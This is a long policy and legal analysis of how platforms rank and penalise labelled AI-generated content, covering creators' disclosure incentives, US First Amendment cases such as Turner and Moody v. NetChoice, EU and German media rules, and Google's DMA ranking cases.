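Meta's penalty for hiding AI use can also reward false labels. Because Meta lifts its limit once a creator adds the label, a photographer wrongly flagged for using AI can recover her reach by falsely declaring that she used it. If a review of the mistake would take days and the photograph is topical, she has good reason to lie. Meta's equal treatment of labelled posts gives her even less reason not to, so the rule that encourages AI users to be honest could encourage some photographers to lie.

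Meta concedes that its AI detection makes mistakes and misses some content, according to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026). Meta is also adding a mark for camera photographs, at first only for those taken in the Instagram app. If that mark spread to ordinary cameras and survived editing, photographers wrongly flagged for using AI would have evidence.

### Punishing concealment instead

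Parity gives creators more reason to be honest about AI by raising the reach of labelled posts. A platform can get the same result by penalising concealment more heavily or detecting it more often, while still demoting labelled content. This is the main alternative to the argument for parity, and the arithmetic shows that it can work.

If the platform demotes labelled videos, the creator's labelled video reaches 40 people. When an unlabelled video still gets 20 viewers after being caught, he labels only if p, the chance of being caught, is at least 75%. If the platform hides caught videos completely, that threshold falls to 60%. If it also limits his whole account, so that he loses 200 viewers on later videos, the threshold falls to 20%, which is lower than under equal treatment when caught videos keep 20 viewers.

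The model of Wu and colleagues allows a broader comparison. The table adds a platform that halves the value of every labelled AI item, including undisclosed items it detects. The table shows the share of creators who do better by labelling AI work than by hiding it, assuming that AI work is as good as human work and k is 0.8. Where there is a penalty, it equals half of what an undetected item earns.

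| Treatment of labelled AI content | Penalty for hiding | Platform catches 60% | Platform catches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human content | No | 23% | 6% |
| Same as human content | Yes | 81% | 22% |
| Halved | No | 0% | 0% |
| Halved | Yes | 62% | 0% |

If platforms catch 60% of unlabelled AI content, the penalty alone increases honesty far more than parity alone, and a legislature that cared only about accurate labels could leave ranking to the platforms. If they catch 25%, the penalty has no effect when the platform also demotes labelled content. Under these assumptions, the penalty starts to work at a detection rate of about 45%. Most platforms exceeded that rate in the September upload test, where the marks were intact, but the estimated rate for real deepfakes was about half that threshold. Parity and the penalty together persuade some creators to label their content at any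 detection rate, though at 25% most would still hide their use of AI.

A penalty's effect depends on its details. If a creator caught by Meta could recover his full reach by adding the label, he would end up with the same 80 viewers as someone who labelled from the start, and labelling would be worthwhile only if Meta caught everybody. In practice he loses the viewers he would have had before his reach is restored, which may be most of them for a video about the day's news and few for a recipe. The main deterrent is Meta's penalty for accounts that repeatedly hide AI use.

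Instagram will also warn creators at upload when it finds a watermark or other signs of AI. This is probably the most useful measure for the careless majority, since it reaches them before they have done anything wrong. But it also helps cheats, because someone who strips the marks from a file and gets no warning learns, at no risk, that the software didn't detect the AI.

Account penalties have little effect on people who can replace an account in minutes. A photographer with ten years of followers would lose a lot, so a modest chance of detection is enough to keep her honest. An operator who runs dozens of AI channels and abandons those that fail loses almost nothing, so his payoff from being caught is about zero at worst. If platforms demote labelled content, he will label only if the chance of detection, p, reaches 60%. Harsher penalties would not change that, but they would hurt established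 creators whom the detector flags by mistake.

Better detection may eventually make equal treatment unnecessary for encouraging honest labelling. Creators deciding whether to label AI content compare how it would fare with and without the label, regardless of how the platform treats human work. If a platform could detect nearly all AI content itself, it could demote all of it, and labelling would bring almost no extra penalty. Deezer uses its own detector in this way, so AI musicians there have little to gain from hiding their use of AI if the detector works as well as the company says. Video platforms rely much more on marks that creators can remove, so demoting labelled content there still mostly penalises creators who disclose their use of AI.

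## Must-carry rules and whom they protect

Even if a legislature were convinced that equal treatment makes labelling more honest, it would have to justify overriding a company's choice of what to show. The closest model is the must-carry rule, a law that requires a distributor to carry certain content it might otherwise drop. The best-known example required American cable companies to carry local television stations, and the courts upheld it.

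Must-carry rules usually have three supports, and labelled AI content fits this pattern poorly. The distributor controls a bottleneck, a route to the audience that speakers cannot easily go around. The law protects a defined class of speakers. The public also has its own reason to want those speakers protected, apart from their wish to be seen.

### Why cable must-carry survived

In 1992 the US Congress ordered cable operators to give some of their channels to local broadcast stations. The operators sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that cable operators were speakers, because choosing which stations to carry is an editorial decision. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, nevertheless applied a fairly lenient test. He reasoned that the rules were content-neutral because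 they favoured broadcasters for how they transmitted their programmes, regardless of the programmes' content.

Content-neutral laws that burden speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Laws that regulate speech based on its content usually face strict scrutiny, and few survive it.

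Even the lenient test required evidence, so the US Supreme Court sent the case back in 1994 for a lower court to establish the facts, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. When the case returned in 1997, the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, finding that the record supported Congress's predictions. The burden on operators was small, since 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply.

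The bottleneck in that case was physical, because a cable household got most of its television through one wire, and the company that owned the wire chose what it carried. The rules protected licensed local stations, which were few enough for an operator to list. The rules' public purpose was to preserve free broadcasts for the many households that had no cable and relied on them. Those broadcasts might disappear if cable operators dropped the local stations and the stations lost income.

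Platforms have a weaker hold on creators than cable operators have on broadcasters. If Snapchat won't recommend the fox video, its creator can upload it to YouTube within minutes, and viewers can watch it there without new wiring. The Court drew a similar contrast between cable and newspapers in 1994, because even a paper with a local monopoly can't stop its readers from buying another. Some creators do depend on one platform, since they can't take their followers with them, and creators would have fewer alternatives if every large platform excluded AI content. Music services have moved some way towards excluding it this year, but YouTube, Instagram and Facebook still recommend labelled videos.

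The protected speakers would be much harder to define than a list of television stations, because anyone could become one by generating a video and labelling it. There would also be far more material to carry. A cable operator had to make room for a handful of stations, whereas wholly AI-generated tracks already make up more than half of Deezer's new uploads. But a parity mandate would require less than must-carry did. It would reserve no places for AI content, and a platform could still reject a dull labelled video if it would reject an equally dull filmed one. That makes it more like an anti-discrimination law, and its closest American precedent is a Texas statute that reached the Supreme Court in 2024.

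Honest labelling is the best public reason for requiring equal treatment. It helps all viewers, including those who never post, and has nothing to do with which opinions reach an audience. Cable's must-carry rules were justified as a way to save a threatened group of speakers. That reason doesn't apply here, since AI tracks' share of new uploads to Deezer has kept growing even though Deezer excludes them from its recommendations.

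### Newspapers, parades and shopping malls

A distributor can invoke the First Amendment against a law requiring it to carry other people's speech only if the law would alter the distributor's own expression. In the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan traced this principle through half a century of cases.

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. The justices had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, but they held that the state could not take over the editor's job of choosing what to print. In a 1995 case, the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston had let in almost everyone except a gay and lesbian group. The Court held that excluding a single message was as much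 an editorial choice as a stricter policy would have been.

*PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) had the opposite outcome. California required a mall to let people hand out leaflets on its property, and the owner lost because he had never claimed that the mall was expressing anything. Law schools that tried to keep out military recruiters lost for the same reason in 2006, since hosting a job interview is not a statement by the school.

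A parity mandate is easiest to defend where a platform resembles the mall. Storing a video for people who have the link involves little editorial choice, and Kagan suggested that direct messaging might differ from a curated feed for a similar reason. A rule that covered only hosting would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that covered ranking, at least against a general video site. Tidal and Bandcamp could argue that a music service that chooses its catalogue is more like a newspaper.

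A legislature can't remove platforms' speech rights by declaring them common carriers, the category that obliges telephone companies to connect every call. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes a 2022 ruling on a Florida law in which a federal appeals court wrote that "neither law nor logic" lets a state do this. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds.

### What the Supreme Court decided about feeds

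In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that supporters said would stop large platforms from silencing conservatives. The Texas law forbade platforms to act against a post because of its viewpoint, including by removing, demonetising or "de-boosting" it or denying it "equal access or visibility". The same law with "AI label" in place of "viewpoint" would require platforms to treat labelled AI content the same as human content in hosting, recommendation, ranking and pay.

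In *Moody*, the US Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts. The platforms' trade associations had challenged the laws as a whole, which requires showing that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. But nobody had examined how the laws affected services such as email or online shops. Kagan still explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Platforms make expressive choices when they use their own written standards to decide what those feeds display and in what order. It didn't matter that they accept nearly everything, or that nobody would mistake a user's post for the company's own opinion.

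Texas's purpose also counted against it. The state wanted to correct the balance of speech on the platforms, and Kagan wrote that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny because a government may not change what private speakers convey to get a mix it prefers. *Turner* didn't help Texas because the government in that case had wanted to keep local broadcasting alive, not to alter what anyone said. Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, calls the opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online" but expects the two cases to take years to resolve.

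Only five of the nine justices joined the part about feeds, and one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately to express doubts. She asked what would happen if an algorithm "just presents automatically to each user whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". Kagan's opinion left that question open in a footnote, saying that the case did not concern feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without independent content standards. Barrett also asked about a platform that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful, in which case perhaps no person has made an expressive choice. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reports her third doubt, about foreign companies whose executives abroad make the decisions.

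Barrett's question about AI matters for platforms that use software to find AI content. If a platform's managers decide to show wholly AI-generated videos to fewer people and use a classifier to pick them out, the software only carries out the managers' choice. Barrett regarded this as protected "even if the algorithm does most of the deleting". But if the managers told a language model to push down "slop" without defining the word, the model would determine what counts as worthless, and a state would have a better argument that nobody's editorial judgment was at stake.

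### Feeds that follow the user

Most feeds combine written standards with predictions about what each viewer will like. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* called it unclear whether a little moderation would protect everything such an algorithm does, and judges have since disagreed on the question.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court in California considered a state law that stops platforms from showing personalised feeds to minors without a parent's consent. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the court that feeds lie on a spectrum from the platform's own message to users' "revealed preferences", and that each company would have to show where its feed belongs. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued individually and were denied preliminary injunctions on 5 August 2026. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, held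 that they had not shown their feeds to be expressive. The companies said the message of their feeds was roughly that the user would find the content interesting. The judge replied that they were relying on predictions from viewing history, and that the result was "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests, even though employees had told the software to maximise engagement.

The companies have appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that the judge refused to suspend the law in the meantime. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, sees the ruling as a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes similar rulings by judges in Washington, DC and New York, who relied on the question *Moody* left open when they let suits against Meta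 and TikTok go ahead.

A Florida federal judge reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mixed feeds when *Moody* returned on remand. The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (18 June 2026) held that "the First Amendment applies to mixed curation", because people write the standards that keep a great deal of content off the platforms. On this view, the technology matters later, when a court decides whether the state's justification is good enough. A platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them watching might have to accept regulation that a newspaper would not.

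Under these rulings, a parity mandate would have the best chance in court against a feed that ranks posts only by users' past behavior, but such a feed has no rule against AI content for the mandate to remove. A platform's rule against AI content, such as Snap's, is the kind of independent content standard that *Moody* protects. Davila could treat a feed as a reflection of users' preferences because the companies said only that users would like what they saw. Snap, by contrast, can say that it values work by people, a preference that doesn't come from any viewer's history.

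One type of penalty does fall in between, the one a prediction model learns from past viewers' responses to labelled videos. Nobody at the company has decided that AI videos deserve less attention, so the "mirror" reasoning fits well. If higher courts accept that reasoning, a state might be able to forbid this use of the label even though it couldn't forbid an announced policy. Platforms would then have a legal reason to replace the unannounced penalty with a published policy.

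### Would a parity mandate survive?

Defenders of a mandate would start by arguing that it is content neutral. An AI label records how somebody made a video, not its subject or opinion, much as the cable rules depended on how a station transmitted its programmes. A mandate would protect labelled campaign adverts for either party, as well as labelled cartoons that concern neither. It would also affect platforms of every political leaning. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, gave weight to a similar point in October when it found that state's social media restrictions for minors likely constitutional. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court as saying that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected". Defenders could also argue that if the legislature's purpose is accurate labelling, it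 isn't trying to improve the mix of speech.

The platforms would reply that the mandate stops them from expressing a view. Snap announced its rule under the title *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, and a feed that leaves out generated videos conveys that human work deserves the audience. Making Snap recommend those videos would alter that message, just as including an unwanted group would have altered the parade's. A law can look neutral to the legislature and still override an editorial judgment about content, and this mandate would do so more directly than the Florida law about minors' accounts did.

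I think platforms have the stronger case when they act on a written policy, and that the equal-treatment mandate is weaker on evidence than on principle. To defend it, the state would have to explain why it needed to control ranking to get honest labels.

In the previous section's model, when platforms catch most hidden AI content, a penalty for hiding it produces more honest labels than equal treatment does, even if platforms demote labelled work. A court could conclude that the state should punish concealment without regulating how platforms rank content. An equal-treatment mandate looks more necessary where detection is poor. But these results are only illustrative, and Congress needed a second round of fact-finding to defend the cable rules. No state has comparable evidence about what creators do when a platform stops demoting labelled work.

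Under current US law, a mandate that overrode a platform's published AI policy in its main feed would probably fail in court. A rule limited to hosting, or to penalties that a model has learned from users, has a real chance of surviving. The outcome for a rule on revenue sharing is harder to predict. A state could present it as ordinary regulation of a business relationship, but the Supreme Court did not separately discuss Texas's ban on demonetising when it sent the law containing that ban back to the lower courts.

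Legislators' public statements would matter too. The US District Court for the Northern District of Florida cited the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks as evidence that Florida's law aimed to curb a supposed liberal bias. If sponsors of a rule for AI content complained that platforms were prejudiced against AI art, they would give the platforms a similar argument.

A court could strike down a mandate for vague wording even if its purpose were sound. Florida also required platforms to apply their standards "in a consistent manner", and the judge thought this provision was likely too vague, because consistency "is often in the eye of the beholder" and the penalties were severe. An order to treat AI and human content "equally" could face the same objection. A rule that ranking must ignore the label is easier to defend, since an auditor can change the label and see whether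 the score changes.

Another Florida provision banned platforms from placing posts by or about political candidates in a more or less prominent position than other posts. The judge called compliance "literally impossible", since every post in a feed is above or below another. A rule requiring equal treatment of labelled AI content and human content would have to restrict the reasons for a post's position rather than the position.

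### Whether AI output counts as speech

Creators' own First Amendment rights wouldn't help them much against a platform, because the amendment restrains governments, not companies. Even full protection for the fox video would give its creator no claim to a place in a feed. A ruling that AI output isn't speech would also do little to support a mandate, because a platform that leaves out generated videos is still choosing what its feed contains.

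American courts have said little on the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The man with the fox video has a much better claim to be speaking, because he chose the subject, picked a result he liked and published it, whereas a chatbot's replies go out without anyone approving them. An account that generates and posts 500 videos a day without anyone watching them first is closer to the chatbot.

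The European Commission makes a similar distinction. In a reply to a formal inquiry, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission said that content a system generates and publishes automatically "does not in itself enjoy any protection" as free expression, because only people hold that right. An EU media law now puts this distinction into practice.

### Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act

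Article 18, which has applied since August 2025, protects news organisations and other media from abrupt moderation by very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before such a platform suspends a media provider's content or restricts its visibility for breaking the platform's terms, it must give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The notice period can be shorter in a crisis, and the rule has exceptions for illegal content and the protection of minors.

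After giving a newspaper a warning and a hearing, the platform can still go ahead. Publishers' associations complain about this, and it makes Article 18 much weaker than must-carry, because it doesn't guarantee the newspaper a place in the feed. It is also unclear how far the procedure applies to ranking. A decision to make one of the newspaper's videos ineligible for recommendation looks like a restriction of visibility, but a formula that gives every AI video a slightly lower score may not involve any decision about the newspaper.

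To qualify, a provider must declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent, that it is overseen by a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and that it does not provide AI-generated content "without subjecting it to human review or editorial control". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), published on 5 February, explain how platforms should collect these declarations. Providers tick boxes on a standard form and may describe how they check AI content, but platforms can't reject a declaration for omitting that description. The guidelines also confirm that Article 18 covers AI-generated content if the provider has reviewed it as declared.

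In the consultation, EMMA and ENPA, the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, asked the Commission to make clear that automated features such as weather updates and live sports and stock tickers should not disqualify a publisher's other content. On a strict reading, a regional newspaper whose website carried AI-written football scores that nobody read before publication could not truthfully make the declaration. It would then lose the 24-hour procedure for its investigations as well as for the scores. The associations agreed that "pure AI media" with no editorial responsibility should get no protection.

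The Commission's final guidelines don't mention tickers, but they give publishers a reasonable argument. One of their examples of useful information is who in the organisation reviews AI content "or" takes editorial responsibility for it, so a sports editor who chose the data source, monitors the ticker and answers for its mistakes might count as exercising control. Taylor Wessing, however, takes editorial control to mean engaging with the content more deeply than a simple check, which would weaken the argument. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

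If a fact-checking group reports that an outlet is publishing unreviewed AI content, the platform should ask the national regulator or the self-regulatory body to confirm the report. A platform may withdraw its acceptance of a declaration once the outlet no longer meets the conditions, but it should not judge the declaration by whether it likes the outlet's content.

Article 18 protects little labelled AI content. The editorial review that exempts AI-written text from the AI Act's labelling duty also helps qualify it for protection under Article 18, so most of the AI-written journalism that Article 18 protects will carry no label. Text that needs a label usually lacks the review that Article 18 requires. The overlap is mainly in images and video, because a broadcaster must label a realistic AI reconstruction even after its editors have approved it, and Article 18 would still protect that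 reconstruction. The fox video would qualify only if its creator worked professionally as a media provider, with editorial standards and somebody to oversee them.

### Section 94 of Germany's Interstate Media Treaty

Germany goes further than the EU on ranking, though it protects a similar group of speakers. Section 94 of its Interstate Media Treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) bars media intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic and editorial offerings whose visibility they influence especially strongly. Media intermediaries are services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's content. The rule's stated purpose is to secure diversity of opinion.

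Under the section, a platform can discriminate in two ways. It can systematically depart from its own published criteria, for or against a particular offering, without an objective reason. Or the criteria themselves can systematically and unfairly hinder journalistic offerings, directly or indirectly.

*Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2024), from LFK, the media authority of Baden-Württemberg, sets out in detail how this should work. The rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2025 if all the state media authorities adopted matching ones. They require a platform that moves a category of content up or down to disclose the category and its aim. They also let the authority judge a platform against the criteria the platform should have published, so it can't avoid the charge of departing from its rules by keeping them secret.

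Suppose a video platform publishes a rule that it shows wholly AI-generated videos to fewer people because its users prefer work by humans. The man with the fox video has no remedy, since his clip isn't journalism. A local newspaper that can't afford presenters might have one if it turns its own reporters' articles into short, labelled videos with generated pictures and a synthetic voice.

Because the platform followed its announced criteria, the newspaper would have to argue that the criteria themselves are unfair. The authority would then weigh both sides' interests in light of the treaty's aim of securing diversity of opinion. The newspaper could argue that its reporters did the journalism, that the rule treats their work like spam, and that the town has no other paper. The platform could point to its users' wishes and the difficulty of checking who reported what. The newspaper's case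 would be fairly strong if the rule made no exception for edited journalism, and weak if the platform offered an exception that the paper had not used.

Small changes to the platform's conduct alter the result:

| What the platform does | Departure from its criteria | Unfair criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the AI rule and applies it to everyone | No | Possible; the authority weighs the interests |
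| Demotes AI videos without disclosing it | Yes, if systematic and without good reason | Possible |
| Publishes the rule but spares one large news group | Yes, if systematic and without good reason | Possible |
| Publishes the rule, but its detector keeps flagging a newspaper's real footage | Probably, if it leaves the fault uncorrected | Possible |

Good reasons for a departure include legal duties, technical limits and protecting the integrity of the service. A platform could therefore probably justify an unannounced measure against a sudden flood of spam. Normally only the affected provider can complain, and LFK expects it to provide evidence, such as data on how easily users can find its posts. The authority acts on its own only in obvious cases. If it finds a violation, the platform must correct its system without delay.

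A platform therefore benefits from publishing its AI policy in both countries. In Germany, publication answers one of the two charges, and in the United States it helps show that the platform has made an editorial judgment. Both systems give a general AI creator little basis for challenging a published policy.

The European rules, like cable must-carry, protect speakers whose loss would leave the public with fewer independent sources. Some labelled AI content comes from such speakers, and a legislature could reasonably protect the newspaper's narrated reports from a blanket demotion. Extending that protection to everything with an AI label would need a different justification, because the label only shows how content was made, and the EU has already decided not to require a 24-hour warning for AI output that nobody reviewed.

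## Search neutrality and unfair ranking

A parity mandate would restrict a platform's reasons for ranking one post below another. Since about 2009, regulators and scholars have argued over a similar restriction on search engines, called search neutrality. This is the principle that a search engine should not rank results by unfair criteria, above all its own commercial interest. Defining an unfair criterion is difficult because search depends on treating pages differently. Someone who searches for "fox in snow" wants ten good results out of millions, so the engine has to rank nearly every page below those few. A rule against all differences in treatment would make search impossible, so a workable rule has to specify which differences it forbids.

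### Grimmelmann's objection and the replies

*Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, a 2010 book chapter by the American law professor James Grimmelmann, finds fault with each principle that campaigners had proposed. Search Engine Land's *Deconstructing "Search Neutrality"* lists the principles. The first, equality, is the idea that engines should not differentiate among websites at all, and it fails immediately. Objectivity, the idea that some results are correct and others incorrect, fails because a person who types "fox" may want the animal, the broadcaster or a pub of that name, and the engine can only estimate which.

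Other principles would protect websites. One would bar engines from cutting off sites that depend on them for visitors, but only one page can come first, so protecting one site's traffic takes traffic from another. Another would require engines to rank only by general rules and never act against a particular site. Spammers study general rules and adapt to them, so this would help the people an engine most needs to keep out.

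These objections rest on a single argument. A regulator needs an objective standard, but search results are guesses about what different people privately want, so any official standard would impose results that users would not have chosen. Grimmelmann predicted that search would become "spammier, more confusing, and less diverse". Matt Cutts recommended the chapter in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. He led Google's work against web spam at the time, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

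The objection applies to the fox videos too. A viewer who wants to know how foxes hunt in snow needs film of a real fox, so a generated video is a worse result for her, however good it looks. Someone choosing a phone wallpaper may not care whether the fox is real. A ranker that must ignore AI origin would work well for the person choosing a wallpaper but badly for the viewer who wants to learn how foxes hunt.

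Supporters of regulation reply that a court doesn't have to know the right order of results to recognise a bad reason for an order. Nobody can prove which of two hotels deserves first place, but an investigator can find out that one came first because the search engine earns a commission on its bookings. Supporters also object that ranking formulas are trade secrets. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained for years that Google ranked it unfairly low. Google could always answer that a neutral formula had ranked the site low for poor quality, and Foundem had no way to check. Competition doesn't solve this, because users never see the pages an engine leaves out and have no reason to switch.

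The two sides have more in common than it seems. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann later described search engines as advisors rather than passive conduits for websites or editors with opinions of their own. An advisor may rank as it likes but owes its client honest advice. On that view, a music service does its job if it recommends fewer AI tracks because its listeners skip them, but not if it does so to please record labels while telling listeners it is for their benefit.

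### Google Shopping

The simplest complaint about unfair ranking is self-preferencing, in which a search engine ranks its own services above comparable ones from others. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for this. The decision covered 13 countries, according to SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024).

According to the Commission, Google dominated general search and showed results from its own price-comparison service in a prominent box with pictures, while competing services appeared as plain links. Google's algorithms could also push those competitors down the page for having little original content, but did not apply to Google's box. The Commission found that the ten results on the first page got about 95% of clicks, and the first result on the second page about 1%. It argued that competitors therefore lost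 visitors they couldn't replace from other sources, however good their service was.

Google was free to penalise pages with little original content. It broke the law by applying that standard to its rivals and exempting itself.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) announced the end of Google's appeals on 10 September 2024. According to a case note on Mondaq, the court held that self-preferencing is not "as a general rule" a departure from fair competition, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the circumstances, which included how much rivals depended on its traffic and how users behaved. A company without such a hold on its market may still put its own products first.

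The case therefore helps the man with the fox video very little. He would have to show that the platform dominates a market and that it demoted his video to favour a competing service of its own. The process is also slow, with seven years between the fine and the final judgment in this case.

### The Digital Markets Act and the decision of July 2026

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes much of this burden of proof in cases against a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others, and requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" ranking conditions. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions for businesses' access to a gatekeeper's app store, search engine or social network.

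On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google Search breached Article 6(5) and fined Google €460 million. Its announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), also covers a separate fine over Google's app store. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), concerns services including shopping, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games.

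PPC Land, a trade news site on search advertising, reports that the Commission's test is met when Google offers a service distinct from search that appears in or beside the results, other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there, and Google treats its own more favourably. The Commission judged similarity by the tasks a service performs, without asking whether customers would switch between them. It counted every form of prominence as ranking, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, its pictures, and what users can do with it on the page.

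The Commission proved unequal treatment mostly by comparing features:

| Search | What Google's own service had | What similar services had |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A preview page with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, and a tab of its own | An enhanced box, but no tab for any single competitor |
| Places | Buttons that open Google Maps | No link to their own maps |
| Sports | A panel of results built mostly from licensed data | Conventional search results |

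Google's main defence was that these units are search results, because the law defines results to include information in any format. The Commission accepted the definition but looked at what each unit does. A unit is no longer just search once people can use it on the page to filter and compare offers to buy something, or to play a game. The clearest example was solitaire, which Google had written itself and had not found on anyone's website.

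Google also argued that the Commission had shown no harm to competitors or users. The Commission replied that it didn't need to, because the DMA applies regardless of a practice's effects on a market. Google could not meet its duty by giving equal prominence only to rivals that became its business partners, since that would make them suppliers to Google's own service.

This partly answers Grimmelmann. The Commission had to identify who owned each service and what treatment each one got, which an outsider can check, but it didn't have to decide which hotel site is best. A rule on AI labels could be just as easy to check if it covered only whether a platform used the label. But ownership is evidence of motive, because a company profits from favouring itself. An AI label provides no such evidence, since a platform may demote labelled videos simply because its users dislike them.

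The Commission let Google either give similar services the same prominence as its own or remove its own. On 8 September Google changed its results in Europe. According to Foo's Reuters article, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, the new page shows one specialised search engine at the top, two more with fewer details, and then a carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google called the change the largest reduction in quality in its 29-year search history. It said tests with millions of users had shown high dissatisfaction, and that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

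Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that all the figures behind the warning come from Google, so nobody outside the company can verify them. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the law, reports a smaller loss from earlier changes, with traffic to hotel websites falling by more than 10%.

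Hotels, airlines and railways have a concern about the remedy that doesn't depend on Google's figures. CER (2026), the European railways' association, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with airline and hotel groups, but asked how Google could comply without favouring online intermediaries over companies that sell directly. A booking site that gains equality with Google's hotel service also gains prominence over the hotel, so someone still has to decide who should be equal to whom. A parity mandate would involve the same kind of choice, because it would equalise labelled AI videos and human ones but leave a platform free to favour studios over amateurs or long videos over short ones.

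Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land (2026). The September appeal reported in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) concerns a separate order. The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the answers that Google's own models write in response to searches, but talks continue on how it applies to them.

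### A penalty for who supplied the content

A second case under the DMA is closer to a penalty on AI content, because it concerns a rule that demotes pages based on where their content came from. Google introduced its site reputation abuse policy in March 2024 and widened it that November. The policy targets what the trade calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation), in which a respected website publishes someone else's pages so that they rank higher than they could on their own. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, quotes Google's example of a payday lender that pays a trusted site to publish its content. Readers think the content comes from the trusted site, and Google's systems treat it that way too.

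Many newspapers earn money from coupon pages, product reviews with affiliate links and sponsored sections, and partners often supply the material. Google enforced its spam policy through manual actions, penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, notes that one such action could remove a source of a publisher's income from search almost overnight.

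ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the Commission, as did three European publishers' associations. The most concrete grievances Kirkwood reports come from Richard Reeves, who runs the Association of Online Publishers. He said Google treated freelancers as third parties, and publishers didn't know what ratio of freelance to staff work would get them into trouble. One publisher dropped its outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and did all the work in-house, but Google penalised it anyway and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves also said that publishers with falling income replace staff with freelancers and look for new commercial lines, but then can't use the freelancers on those lines.

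Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, suspected a commercial motive. He said that Google had launched its own coupon services directly after penalising rival ones. If so, a seemingly neutral rule would have reduced competition for Google's own services. But Höppner was arguing his clients' case, and the Commission has made no such finding.

Google defended itself with the argument about spam that Grimmelmann had made fifteen years earlier, saying the investigation risked "rewarding bad actors and degrading the quality of search results". JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* reports that Google also cited a German court ruling in favour of its anti-spam efforts. Google has a point about the payday lender, whose page benefits from a reputation that others earned, but its argument is weaker when a newspaper's own staff write a coupon page.

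The Commission opened its investigation under Articles 6(5) and 6(12) on 13 November 2025 and aimed to finish within 12 months. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025), the Commission was examining whether the demotions affected publishers' freedom to conduct legitimate business, innovate and work with outside suppliers. Google made an offer in May 2026 but has not published the full terms. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reports that Google was willing to change how the policy applied to news sites and to make its effects more transparent.

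Google then announced a broader change on 28 August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google said that from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Nothing changes elsewhere, so the same coupon page can rank differently in Dublin and in London. Eligible sites can also take disputes to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

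Google's change to its EU spam policy is not a full repeal, although a Commission spokesman quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) welcomed "the repeal of this policy". Google says it may still separate the affected section from the rest of the site in its systems, so that over time the section ranks independently. Suppose a coupon page would score 50 by itself and gains 30 from the newspaper's reputation. Its total of 80 beats a specialist coupon site's 60. A manual action could push the page far down the results. Separation would leave it with its own 50, still below the specialist's 60. Publishers escape manual actions but may not get their old traffic back.

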